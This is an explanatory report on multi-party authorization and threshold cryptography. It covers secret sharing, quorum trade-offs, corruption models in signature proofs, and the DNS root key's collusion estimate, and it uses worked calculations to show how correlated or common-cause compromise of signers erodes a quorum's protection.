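# Collusion thresholds and the assumption that signers are compromised independently

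## What is multi-party authorization?

Multi-party authorization means allowing a dangerous or valuable action only when several people or devices agree to it. It guards against a thief who breaks into one account, or a trusted employee who turns dishonest or makes a mistake.

Suppose a company keeps its reserves in one bank account, and the bank will release more than a million dollars only if at least three of five named officers approve. Each officer is a signer, a person or device whose approval counts towards an authorization. The rule is a 3-of-5 quorum. In general, an m-of-n quorum requires approval from at least m of the n signers, and m is called the threshold. The company can still make a payment this large when two officers are ill, as long as the other three approve, but two officers who agree to rob it can't move the money on their own.

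### Quorums, separated duties and split keys

The term covers arrangements that work in different ways. In quorum approval, several people approve the same act. The three officers all look at the same payment, with one amount and one recipient, so one officer's bad judgment or bad faith is not enough to release it. The security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the two-signer version "dual authorization". G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces the text, which requires two authorized individuals to approve a privileged command and says organizations should consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Quorum approval does not protect the system that counts the approvals. If the bank's software records three ticks in a database and then signs the transfer with one ordinary key, anyone who controls the database or the key can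 release the payment without any officer's approval.

Separation of duties splits a task into steps that different people must perform, so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, a clerk enters an invoice, a manager authorizes the payment and an accountant later checks the bank statement. NIST's *SoD* gives the example of a paycheck, which the person who prepares it should not also be able to authorize. In computer systems, the staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit of them, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. This separation makes it hard for one person both to commit a fraud and to hide it. A quorum by itself does not do this, since five officers who approve payments and also keep the books could pass a false payment and then cover it up. But each step may still rest on one person's judgment, so if the clerk's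 false invoice looks genuine to the manager, no second manager reviews it.

Quorum rules and separation of duties are not always treated as distinct. NIST's glossary entry, for example, counts the two-person rule as a "dynamic" form of separation of duties, in which any authorized user may act first and any different authorized user second. The distinction is still useful because an adversary facing a quorum can target whichever m of the n signers look weakest, while one facing separated duties must win over the holder of each particular step, weak or not.

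Threshold cryptography splits a secret key into shares so that m holders together can use it but fewer cannot. This removes the weak point in the bank's database, because the approvals themselves produce the signature and no complete key is stored in one place for a thief to copy. But the method cannot detect what the holders believe or intend. If an honest officer mistakenly approves a fraudulent payment, the officer's share still works. The method also doesn't prevent the same people from preparing, approving and auditing a payment. Organizations that take these risks seriously therefore tend to combine threshold cryptography with software approval rules and separation of duties.

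### How to split a secret

The obvious physical method, a cabinet with many padlocks, quickly becomes impractical. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens if and only if at least six of them are present. Every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. No two groups can lack the key to the same lock, because together they would include at least six people who could not open the cabinet. There are 462 possible groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

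Shamir replaced the locks with points on a curve. The simplest case, a 2-of-3 scheme, uses a straight line, because two points determine a line but infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

Take the secret to be the number 7, and do all arithmetic modulo the prime 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The person who sets up the scheme, known as the dealer, draws a slope at random from 0 to 10. Say it comes out as 3. The line is then

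q(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11),

and the secret is its height at x = 0. The dealer hands out the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- q(1) = 10, which goes to Alice
- q(2) = 13, which leaves 2, and goes to Bob
- q(3) = 16, which leaves 5, and goes to Carol

Alice and Carol can recover the secret without Bob. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the height changes by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so each step adds 3. Going one step back from Alice's point gives 10 − 3 = 7. Bob and Carol also get 7. Their heights differ by 3 over one step, and going two steps back from Bob's point gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

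Alice alone learns nothing. Her share says only that the secret plus the slope equals 10 modulo 11, and every possible secret fits that equation with exactly one slope:

| If the secret were | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the slope would be | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| and Carol would hold | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

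Since the dealer drew the slope at random, with all eleven values equally likely, Alice has no reason to prefer one column over another. The modular arithmetic matters for this. With ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, a share of 10 would tell Alice that the secret was smaller than 10. (With so small a prime she could of course guess, and be right one time in eleven. Real keys call for primes with dozens of digits.)

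Higher thresholds need higher-degree polynomials. For the company's 3-of-5 rule, the dealer would use a parabola, because it takes three points to determine one. In general, a threshold of m uses a polynomial of degree m − 1 with random coefficients, and m − 1 shares still leave every value of the secret equally likely. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security, because no amount of computing power helps. An adversary with too few shares has to obtain more from the people or machines that hold them.

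George Blakley found a different construction in the same year. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019) explains that the secret is the horizontal coordinate of a point in the plane, and each holder receives a non-vertical line through that point. One line leaves every horizontal position possible, but any two lines cross at the point and reveal the secret. For a threshold above two, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents replace the lines.

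Two other features of Shamir's scheme affect how well it resists capture. The dealer can draw a new curve through the same secret and issue new shares, which cannot be combined with a stolen old share to recover the secret. The dealer can also give some people several shares. In Shamir's example, a company's president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each ordinary executive one, so with a threshold of three the president can sign cheques alone. The threshold counts shares, not people, so an adversary who wins over the president has the whole quorum.

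### Using a key without putting it back together

Secret sharing protects a key in storage, but a conventional program needs the whole key to sign anything. In Shamir's own proposal for signing company cheques, executives insert magnetic cards into a device that rebuilds the key from any three of them, signs, and destroys the copy. The device briefly holds the complete key, so an adversary who has tampered with the device can steal it.

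Threshold signing avoids that moment. Each holder uses a share to compute part of the signature, and the parts combine into a valid signature. Brandão and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, a long-established signature method in which the signer treats the message as a number and raises it to a secret power modulo a public number N. Anyone can check the result by raising it to a public power, which recovers the message.

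A toy version fits on paper. Let N be 33, the public power 3 and the secret power 7. To sign the message 2, the owner of the whole key computes 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 29 modulo 33. Now split the secret power into 5, 9 and 13. These add up to 27, which is as good as 7, because powers repeat every 20 steps for this N. The three holders work separately:

- 2⁵ leaves 32
- 2⁹ leaves 17
- 2¹³ leaves 8

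Multiplying 32, 17 and 8 gives 4,352, which is 29 modulo 33, the same signature as before. Nobody computed the number 7 to get it. A bank that checks the signature finds that 29³ is 2 modulo 33, and cannot tell that three parties produced it.

This example needs all three holders. RSA schemes that work with any m of n holders also exist, but their shares and final combination are more complicated, partly because the holders must not learn at what point the powers repeat. In the simple version, the dealer knows the entire key at the start. Some protocols avoid this by letting the holders generate the key jointly, so that no one ever has all of it. These protocols are easier to build for some other signature methods than for RSA.

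A related design, the multi-signature, gives each signer a separate key and combines their signatures into one short signature. It can reveal who signed, which helps an investigation, whereas an ordinary threshold signature conceals the signers' identities. Standards for the field are still being developed. NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* lists a first call for schemes among its main publications, as well as a workshop NIST organized in January 2026.

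### Harder to capture, easier to block

Requiring everyone's approval every time would block action whenever someone fell ill, lost a device or disagreed. Shamir described the dilemma for stored keys. One accident can destroy a single well-guarded copy. Keeping many copies protects against accidents but makes the key easier to steal. A threshold lets the designer choose a balance between these risks.

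For an m-of-n quorum, an adversary has to capture m signers to push an action through. To stop an action, it is enough that n − m + 1 signers refuse or go missing. With five signers the options are these:

| Threshold m | Signers an adversary must capture | Missing or unwilling signers that block the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of signers, raising resistance to capture lowers resistance to blocking by the same amount. Shamir recommended the middle row, where n = 2m − 1. A 3-of-5 scheme, for example, survives the loss of any two shares and also the theft of any two. He also noted that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group with conflicting interests, and that the choice of m and n determines how large a minority must be to block a decision.

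Adding signers without changing m makes a quorum much harder to block, as in a move from 3-of-5 to 3-of-9, but it also gives the adversary nine people to try instead of five, and the adversary still needs only three of them. Brandão and colleagues warn against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security. They also describe a subtler form of blocking, in which one corrupted participant in the three-holder RSA scheme above can ruin the signature by submitting a wrong number, without refusing anything. Multi-party authorization also takes time, and in its text on dual authorization, NIST tells organizations to weigh the risk of requiring a second approver where an immediate response is necessary.

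### Where organizations use it

Payments are the oldest case, and in 1979 Shamir already described three signatures on a company cheque as the standard solution. Firms that hold cryptocurrency for customers use wallets that can spend only with signatures from, for example, two of three keys. Companies that issue certificates for secure websites keep their most sensitive keys in hardware that several operators must unlock together, and the root key of the internet's domain-name system is used only at ceremonies that require several key-holders. The best-known example is a nuclear weapons launch, which needs correct commands from two different people.

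AI companies have adopted multi-party authorization to protect model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a post of July 2023, recommended that no employee have standing access to critical systems and that each have to ask a coworker for temporary access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had introduced such a control for its own weights. An employee who wants access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

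This is a 2-of-n quorum, with the requester as one of the two. Anthropic claims only that it makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. The company also excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats this level of security has to withstand. It defined them as people who have access to the systems that process the weights or who can request it, so the exclusion covers everyone who could be the requester.

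### Ways to capture a signer

A captured signer is one whose approval the adversary can obtain, by whatever means. The means differ in what the signer knows and why the approval comes:

| Means | What the signer knows | Why the approval comes |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the key or share | Nothing | The adversary uses the key directly |
| Deception | Believes the action to be something else | Honest approval of a false description |
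| Persuasion | Knows what the action is | Has come to think it justified |
| Bribery | Knows the action and that it is wrong | Payment |
| Coercion | Knows the action and that it is wrong | Fear |
| Collusion begun by signers | Knows the action and helps to plan it | Shared gain or a shared cause |

Deception and persuasion overlap, because persuaders also lie. A workable test is whether the signer could correctly describe the action. An officer who thinks they are approving a transfer to a regular supplier, but is sending the money to a thief's account, has been deceived. An officer who knows the money is going to a stranger, and approves the transfer because they believe an emergency requires it, has been persuaded, even if the emergency is invented.

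Signers collude when they knowingly act together against the purpose of the rule, but this is only one of several ways the rule can be defeated. Three officers who are deceived into signing have not colluded, and may never have spoken to each other, yet the company loses just as much money. The official vocabulary is therefore somewhat narrow. In the NIST text, separation of duties is meant to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", and the advice to rotate approvers is also aimed at people who might conspire. Anthropic's list of attack routes is broader and includes phishing, device theft and the coercion of employees.

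An adversary can also combine methods. Under the company's 3-of-5 rule, it could steal one officer's key, deceive a second and bribe a third, and the bank would count three valid approvals. How much protection the rule provides therefore depends on whether compromising the second and third officers is as difficult as compromising the first.

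## What exactly do these schemes assume about signers?

The cryptographic proofs for threshold schemes assume only that fewer than m signers are corrupted. They allow a single adversary to control all the corrupted signers and coordinate them perfectly. They do not assume that signers are independent, meaning that capturing one does little to help capture the next, although people often say that threshold cryptography assumes this. The designer of a real quorum relies on independence when arguing that no adversary will capture m signers.

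### What the proofs promise

Cryptographers prove a threshold signature scheme secure by imagining a contest. The adversary takes over some signers, learns their shares and makes them send whatever messages it likes. It can also ask the honest signers to sign messages of its choosing. It wins if it obtains a valid signature on a message that the honest signers did not agree to sign. The proof shows that an adversary with fewer than m signers could win only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

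At the company with the 3-of-5 rule, a thief who controls any two officers still can't sign a payment. It doesn't matter whether the two are married, fell for the same phishing email, or planned the theft together, because the proof already assumes the thief has full use of both shares.

A scheme that requires three officers to approve a payment is secure only until a thief controls three of them. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) proposes a system for guarding cryptocurrency in which each approval requires both an ordinary signing key and a share of a separate secret, typically stored elsewhere. A thief who copies three officers' signing keys but none of their shares generally cannot move the money, but three bribed officers can, because each has both. Porechna describes the threshold as "an assumption about member independence that no authorization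 cryptography replaces".

### Choosing whom to corrupt

Proofs differ in when the adversary must choose which signers to corrupt. Under static corruption, it must choose them all before the protocol starts. Under adaptive corruption, it can take over one signer, read everything on that signer's device and use what it finds to choose the next. Real attackers are adaptive. Brandão and colleagues give the example of one who waits to see which machine the others elect as leader and then breaks into it. But *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) describes static corruption as the standard model.

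For a small quorum, the difference between a static and an adaptive adversary hardly matters. Suppose a scheme is secure against a static adversary who corrupts two of five officers. That adversary could guess which two an adaptive adversary would pick. There are ten pairs, so the guess is right at least one time in ten. An adaptive attack can therefore succeed at most ten times as often as the best static one, and its chance of success is still negligible. But with 100 signers, of whom 49 may be corrupt, there are about 10²⁹ possible groups, and the same argument no longer gives a useful bound.

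Large groups therefore need a direct proof of adaptive security, and two papers from 2025 suggest that such proofs will be hard to find. Ciampi, Crites and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Security of Key-Unique Threshold Signatures*, studied schemes in which each public key corresponds to exactly one secret key, as it does in many schemes compatible with widely used signature methods. They showed that broad classes of proof cannot work for these schemes once the adversary corrupts more than a certain fraction of the threshold. For schemes based on Schnorr signatures, a popular method, the fraction is about half. If a signature takes eleven signers, the scheme ought to survive ten corruptions, but a proof of the usual kind cannot get past five. (The theorem strictly concerns groups whose size grows with the length of the keys, so eleven is only an illustration.)

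Crites and Stewart went further and described a possible attack on a wide range of Schnorr schemes, including every variant of FROST, one of the best-known designs. They conclude that nobody can prove these schemes fully secure against adaptive corruption without modifying them or assuming a newly defined search problem is hard. Neither paper presents a working forgery.

These results matter to people who build large signing networks, but they only address whether an adversary with fewer than m shares can sign without the rest. Even the strongest adaptive definition lets the adversary corrupt at most m − 1 signers. It leaves open whether the first officer's address book and old emails make the next officer easier to fool.

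### Why a deceived signer falls outside the guarantee

Cryptographers do not count a signature as a break of the scheme if honest signers agreed to produce it, even if somebody tricked them into it. Otherwise, every legitimate signature would count as a break. They call such a signature a "trivial forgery".

They disagree about where the exception begins. Cremers, Peltonen and Zhao (2024), in *An Extended Hierarchy of Security Notions for Threshold Signature Schemes*, set out five levels that Bellare, Tessaro and Zhu had proposed earlier. Suppose that a thief controls one of the company's five officers outright and is trying to deceive the others into approving a false payment:

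- At the weakest level, the guarantee lapses for this payment as soon as a single honest officer approves it. The thief has only two approvals out of three, but a scheme could let the payment through and still meet the definition.
- At the next level, the guarantee lapses when the honest approvals and the corrupted officers together reach the threshold. Here the thief must deceive two officers.
- Higher up, the honest officers must also have answered the same request, so the thief cannot combine an approval from a request on Monday with one from a different request on Thursday.
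- At the highest level, every honest officer whom the request names must have answered it.

A company should prefer the higher levels, since they prevent a thief from exploiting stray approvals. But at every level, a thief who controls one officer can still succeed if two others are deceived about the same request. The definitions cover the message an officer signed but not what the officer thought it meant.

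The exception also covers an officer whose screen shows one payment while the signing device approves another. In the mathematical model, the honest signer is whatever holds the share and follows the protocol, which here is the device.

### Three meanings of "independent"

A designer needs a reason to believe that an adversary who has captured two officers won't capture a third. The usual reason is that the officers are independent, but "independent" can mean at least three things.

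Statistical independence means that learning that one signer has been compromised does not change the probability that another has been. The designer can therefore multiply the individual probabilities. If each signer has a one-in-ten chance of being compromised, the chance that three particular signers are all compromised is one in a thousand.

A weaker claim is that the officers are independent once the attacker's skill is known. Suppose that half of all con artists are amateurs, who fool any given officer one time in ten, and half are experts, who succeed nine times in ten. If the company knew which kind was calling, it would learn nothing about the next officer's reaction from the first officer's. Because the company does not know, the officers' reactions are not statistically independent, even though no officer influences another. Before the first call, each officer has a 50% chance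 of being fooled. Once one has been fooled, the caller is probably an expert, and the chance for the next officer rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Additive effort means that each additional officer takes the adversary about as much effort to compromise as the first, so a threshold of three makes an attack roughly three times as hard as an attack on one person.

These claims can come apart in almost any combination:

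| Attack on the five officers | Statistically independent? | Independent once skill is known? | Additive effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief spends $100,000 on a convincing fake message and sends it to all five. Each falls for it with a known 20% chance, whatever the others do | Yes | Yes | No |
| A con artist of unknown skill spends a week on each officer | No | Yes | Yes |
| The officers' phones may all share a flaw. To use it, a thief must steal each phone and work on it for a week | No | No | Yes |
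| The phones may all share a flaw that works over the internet | No | No | No |

An argument for one of these claims therefore doesn't support the others. A security team might show that its officers work in different countries, never speak to each other and respond differently to test emails. That is decent evidence for the first two claims, at least against senders as skilled as those who wrote the test emails, but it is not evidence that a thief would have to spend three times as much to compromise three officers as to compromise one.

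### A threshold does not measure difficulty

In NISTIR 8214, NIST's report on threshold cryptography, Brandão and colleagues list the features that anyone proposing a threshold scheme should describe. One of these is how compromise can occur across the nodes, the machines or parties that hold shares. They give three possibilities: "common; independent; sequential". In the ordinary sense of these words, one weakness might expose all the nodes together, each node might have its own weakness, or the attacker might have to compromise them one after another.

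Elsewhere, the report uses "independent" to mean that an attack that works on one node does not work on another. In another place, it means that the attacker must spend separate time or computation on each node, which is closer to additive effort. Both properties are useful, but a system can have one without the other. For example, a thief may be able to use the same trick on five identical safes but need a separate week for each.

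The report also recommends asking whether an attacker can attack the nodes in parallel or only in sequence. This matters for human signers too, because if a con artist has to finish with one officer before starting on the next, the first may become suspicious and warn the others. Approaching all five within the same hour leaves much less time for a warning.

Brandão and colleagues then ask whether a threshold scheme is at least harder to break than a single key when the nodes really do fail independently. Their answer is "not necessarily". A scheme with more nodes gives the attacker more targets, and if nodes can go from safe to compromised but never back, compromises build up over time. The numbers for the company's 3-of-5 rule show how this happens. Suppose that each officer's key has a 10% chance of being stolen each year, statistically independent of the others, and that nobody notices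 the thefts or replaces the keys:

| Years in use | Chance that a thief has a given single key | Chance that a thief has at least three of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 41% | 33% |
| 7 | 52% | 54% |
| 10 | 65% | 77% |

The quorum is more than ten times as safe as one key in the first year, but less safe than one key by the seventh. The same reversal occurs whenever p, the chance that a given signer is compromised, exceeds one half, whether because time has passed or because the attacker is skilled. An attacker with a 90% chance of fooling any given officer will defeat a 3-of-5 quorum 99% of the time, even if the officers are fooled independently. Issuing fresh shares regularly helps against slow theft, but not against an attacker who can fool most officers.

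More generally, Brandão and colleagues explain in Section 5.4.3 of the report that we can't tell from a threshold value alone how hard it is to compromise that many nodes. If all the nodes run an operating system with the same bug, an attacker who finds it may take over every node with almost no extra effort. The scheme is then as easy to break as one that keeps the whole key on a single node with that bug. Nodes may also have other things in common, including hardware designs, physical locations and passwords.

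They also note that the effort an attack requires may be unpredictable until the attack takes place, a difficulty that more careful design does not remove. A designer who claims that five machines would take five times the work to compromise as one is guessing about methods that attackers have not yet revealed. The guess is probably worse for five people, since nobody can inspect an officer's judgment for flaws in advance.

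### What separated duties assume

Separation of duties usually has no proof and no explicit limit on how many people can be corrupted. It implicitly assumes that at least one of the people whose steps an adversary needs will remain both honest and undeceived. NIST's phrase "without collusion" covers only the honesty part of that assumption.

An adversary can choose the weakest signers in a quorum, but not when duties are separated. In the company's accounts department, however, the manager may rely on the clerk's work, so deceiving the clerk can make it easier to deceive the manager. Separating duties is stronger than a quorum only if the first effect is larger than the second.

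### A worked example: the internet's root key

The operators of the domain name system have put their assumption about signers into numbers, so outsiders can check it. The system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. It guards against forged answers with a chain of digital signatures that has the root key at the top. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that this key is kept in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect interference.

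Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the internet coordination body ICANN, manages the key-signing key (KSK) for the DNS root zone. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) requires at least seven people from four roles to use the key. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness must enter the safe room together. Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs, give access to the signing device and the materials that activate it. Three of seven crypto officers must then unlock those materials with their own physical keys. Nobody may hold more than one of these roles, and auditors may hold none.

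PTI says these combinations make the probability of finding a group of conspirators "less than one in a million", assuming 5% of trusted people are dishonest. It does not show the calculation, but the first edition, *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues, 2010), gives the number of people in each role, which is enough to reconstruct it.

The chance that all four ceremony administrators are honest is 0.95⁴, or 0.815, so the chance that at least one is dishonest is 0.185. Among the seven crypto officers, the chances that none, one or two are dishonest are 0.698, 0.257 and 0.041, which leaves 0.0038 for three or more.

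| Role | People needed | Chance that enough of them are dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrators | 1 of 4 | 0.185 |
| Internal witnesses | 1 of 4 | 0.185 |
| Safe controllers, first pair | 1 of 2 | 0.0975 |
| Safe controllers, second pair | 1 of 2 | 0.0975 |
| Crypto officers | 3 of 7 | 0.0038 |

The crypto officers alone are far from enough, since 0.0038 is almost 4,000 in a million. Multiplying all five rows gives about 1.2 in a million, slightly above the stated limit. The designers may have counted only the cases in which exactly the required number in each role is dishonest, which gives 0.95 in a million. The chance that seven particular people are all dishonest would be 0.05⁷, less than one in a billion. The combined figure is over a thousand times higher because the conspirators can be any of the 19 people who hold these roles.

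A backup provides a second route to the key. In 2010, using it took five of the seven recovery key shareholders and one of the four ceremony administrators, and the chance of such collusion works out at about 1.1 in a million. By 2020 it also required an internal witness and a safe controller, which reduced the chance to about one in 50 million if each role still had the same number of people.

The excess over one in a million is trivial compared with the uncertainty about the inputs. Richard Lamb of ICANN, who helped design the system, described it in a talk a few months after the first ceremony. His speaker's notes, in Lamb (2010), *DNSSEC Root Signing HowTo, Lessons Learned, and Future Impact*, include the line "internal collusion – pick a number: 1 in a million?" PTI also gives no source for the 5%. If the true rate were 10%, the same calculation would give about 110 in a million, about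 90 times as much.

The multiplication also requires statistical independence, both within each role and between roles. If a single event had a one-in-10,000 chance of corrupting everyone, that risk alone would be about 80 times as large as the calculated risk. The operators have taken steps to make independence more plausible. According to Lamb's slides, the crypto officers and recovery key shareholders are volunteers from the wider internet community, and the first group came from countries as far apart as Benin, Brazil, Japan and New Zealand. The people in the other roles work for PTI or ICANN, so they are likely to share employers, colleagues and office systems.

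The calculation is too cautious in assuming that dishonest people always find each other and agree to cooperate. It is also too optimistic, because the 5% counts only dishonest people and leaves out an honest officer who approves the wrong thing or whose family is threatened. Lamb's notes mention threats and bribes as possible causes of collusion, but the calculation has no separate term for an outsider who uses them.

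The calculation also leaves out a way around the crypto officers. Kolkman (2015), a community member who attends the ceremonies, explains in *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony* that the device and the smart cards that activate it are in the same building so that ICANN staff can use the key in an emergency. They would drill open the deposit boxes, tear the sealed bags and take the cards. If the people in the four staff roles could do this by themselves, the chance that enough of them were dishonest would be about 1 in 3,000. The crypto officers protect against this attack mainly by detecting it afterwards. It would be hard to hide from them because they inspect the boxes and bags at the ceremonies, which take place every three months.

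## How much protection is lost when signers fail together?

A 3-of-5 quorum can lose almost all its advantage over a single signer when one skilled attacker or one shared weakness causes most of the captures. This can happen even if each signer has only a one-in-twenty chance of being captured. If signers fail independently, a 3-of-5 quorum is still worse than a single signer when an adversary can capture most of the signers it approaches.

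The calculations below all use the company's five officers and start with a 5% chance that any given officer is captured (p = 0.05). The operators of the internet's root key assumed the same rate for dishonest staff. The inputs are illustrative, and the results are this report's own calculations, not measurements of any real quorum.

### If the officers are independent

Suppose first that the officers are statistically independent. To capture exactly three of them, the adversary must succeed with three (0.05³) and fail with the other two (0.95²). There are ten ways to pick three officers from five, so the probability is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.00113. Adding the cases in which four or all five officers fall gives

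P(capture) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.0012.

This is the binomial formula. For any other m-of-n quorum, one adds the same kind of term for each number of captured signers from m to n.

The quorum would fall in about one in 860 attacks, which makes it 43 times as safe as a single officer. Larger quorums are safer still, and a 5-of-9 quorum would fall in only about one in 30,000.

### When attackers differ in skill

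Suppose instead that attackers differ in skill, but their average probability of capturing any given officer is still 0.05. One attacker in twenty is an expert who succeeds with probability 0.9, and the other nineteen each succeed with probability 0.0053.

| Attacker | Share of attacks | Chance of capturing a given officer | Chance of capturing the quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5% | 0.9 | 0.991 |
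| Ordinary | 95% | 0.0053 | 0.0000014 |
| All attackers together | 100% | 0.05 | 0.0496 |

The risk has risen about 43-fold, from 0.0012 to about 0.050, which eliminates the whole benefit of having a quorum. Nearly all of the risk comes from the experts, and an expert who can capture one officer can almost always capture three.

As with the con artist of unknown skill, the officers do not influence one another, but the first capture is strong evidence that an expert is at work. Experts account for 90% of individual captures, so once one officer is captured, the next officer's chance of capture rises from 5% to 81%. The correlation between any two officers' captures is 0.80, where 0 means no association and 1 means that either both are captured or neither is.

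Differences among the officers are much less of a worry than differences among the attackers. Suppose two officers are incorruptible and the other three each have a one-in-twelve chance of capture. The average chance is still 0.05, but if the officers are independent, the risk to the quorum is (1/12)³, or about 0.0006, half of what it was with five equal officers. When the average is this low, making independent officers' chances unequal never raises the risk above that of five equal officers.

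### A shared cause sets a floor

Engineers met a similar problem with spare pumps and valves, which sometimes failed along with the originals. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe these as multiple failures with a shared cause, which can defeat the purpose of redundancy. They credit the nuclear industry with leading work on the problem and date the first guideline on modelling it to 1975.

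The simplest model adds one number, β (beta), the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. According to *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a PTC software manual, the model assumes that a common cause makes every component in the group fail at once. The model is crude, but Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call it the de facto choice and attribute this to its inclusion in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems.

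Applied to the officers, a β of one tenth means that a tenth of each officer's 5% risk comes from events that capture everybody, such as a flaw in the approval software that all five use. An event of this kind has probability 0.005. The remaining 0.045 or so is independent, and it adds a little under 0.0009 to the risk that three officers fall. The total is 0.0059, about five times the figure for independent officers. (PTC's version ignores the independent part when it calculates multiple failures, which would leave 0.005.)

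Adding signers reduces only the independent part:

| Quorum | All captures independent | A tenth of captures have a common cause | Attackers vary in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.0073 | 0.0109 | 0.0487 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0012 | 0.0059 | 0.0496 |
| 4-of-7 | 0.0002 | 0.0051 | 0.0499 |
| 5-of-9 | 0.00003 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 |

With a common cause, the risk can't fall below 0.005, however many signers the company adds. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because an event that compromises every signer meets any threshold, including unanimity. The company can reduce this minimum risk only by making the shared event less likely.

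In the last column, the risk rises slightly as the quorum grows from three to nine. An expert almost always compromises a larger quorum and an ordinary attacker almost never does, so the risk approaches the share of attackers who are experts.

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause compromises every signer, but real causes often compromise only some. Rausand and Lundteigen also cover the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock gives each component a fixed probability of failing. The expert attacker is like such a shock, with a 0.9 probability of compromising each officer.

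The common cause may also be a person who is not a signer. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) models voters whose private judgments are independent given the truth, but whose final votes are correlated because an opinion leader may influence them. Suppose that each officer follows the chief executive's view of a payment half of the time and otherwise decides alone with the usual 5% risk, and that the adversary has a 5% chance of deceiving the chief executive. If the adversary succeeds, each officer approves the payment with probability 0.525, and if it fails, with probability 0.025. The chance that the adversary obtains a quorum is then 0.027, about 24 times the figure for independent officers. Testing officers one at a time would not reveal this increase, because each officer's overall risk is still 0.05.

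### How nuclear engineers adjust for dependence

Nuclear plants often have a second person check the first person's work. If each makes a given mistake 5% of the time, both will make it 0.25% of the time only if there is no dependence between them. Swain and Guttmann (1980) warned against assuming this in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for the US nuclear regulator, where they called such a lack of dependence "most unusual".

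They distinguished two ways failures can be linked. Under direct dependence, the first failure changes the conditions for the second, for example by making the next task harder. Under common-cause dependence, a shared factor such as stress affects both. In practice, they asked the analyst to judge the overall strength of the dependence without trying to separate the two.

Their method is known as THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. It has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance of a second failure after a first. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reproduce the formulas from the handbook's 1983 edition. For two officers at p = 0.05, with capture in place of error, they give:

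| Dependence | Chance for the second officer once the first has fallen | At p = 0.05 | Chance that both fall | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1 × |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.0975 | 0.0049 | 2 × |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.186 | 0.0093 | 3.7 × |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.525 | 0.0263 | 10.5 × |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 20 × |

Yang and Park show that all five formulas are versions of one expression, a + (1 − a)p, where a is the degree of dependence. From the first level to the fifth, a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. When both officers have the same p, a is the correlation between them. On this scale, the earlier common-cause example with a β of one tenth has a correlation of about 0.10, between low and moderate. The earlier mixture of experts and ordinary attackers has a correlation of 0.80, well above high. Swain and Guttmann put no level between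 high and complete because they expected one to make little difference.

The effect grows with each additional signer. If each officer's dependence on the previous one is high, the chance that three particular officers are all compromised is 0.05 × 0.525 × 0.525, or 0.014. If the compromises were independent, it would be 0.000125, about 110 times smaller.

The numbers in the formulas are less certain than their precision suggests. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented technical basis for the weights and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park's preliminary estimates, from student operators on a simulator, range from 20% to 100%. Swain and Guttmann said there were no set rules for choosing among the three middle levels, and in the table above, picking high instead of low makes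 the answer more than five times as large.

Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, argue on mathematical grounds that THERP does not cover the range of possible dependence consistently. For example, suppose that an adversary captures one officer in 20% of all attacks and a second officer in only 5%. Under complete dependence, the second officer is always captured when the first is, so both would be captured in 20% of attacks. But they can't both be captured more often than the second officer is, so if the first is captured, the chance that the second is too can be at most 25%.

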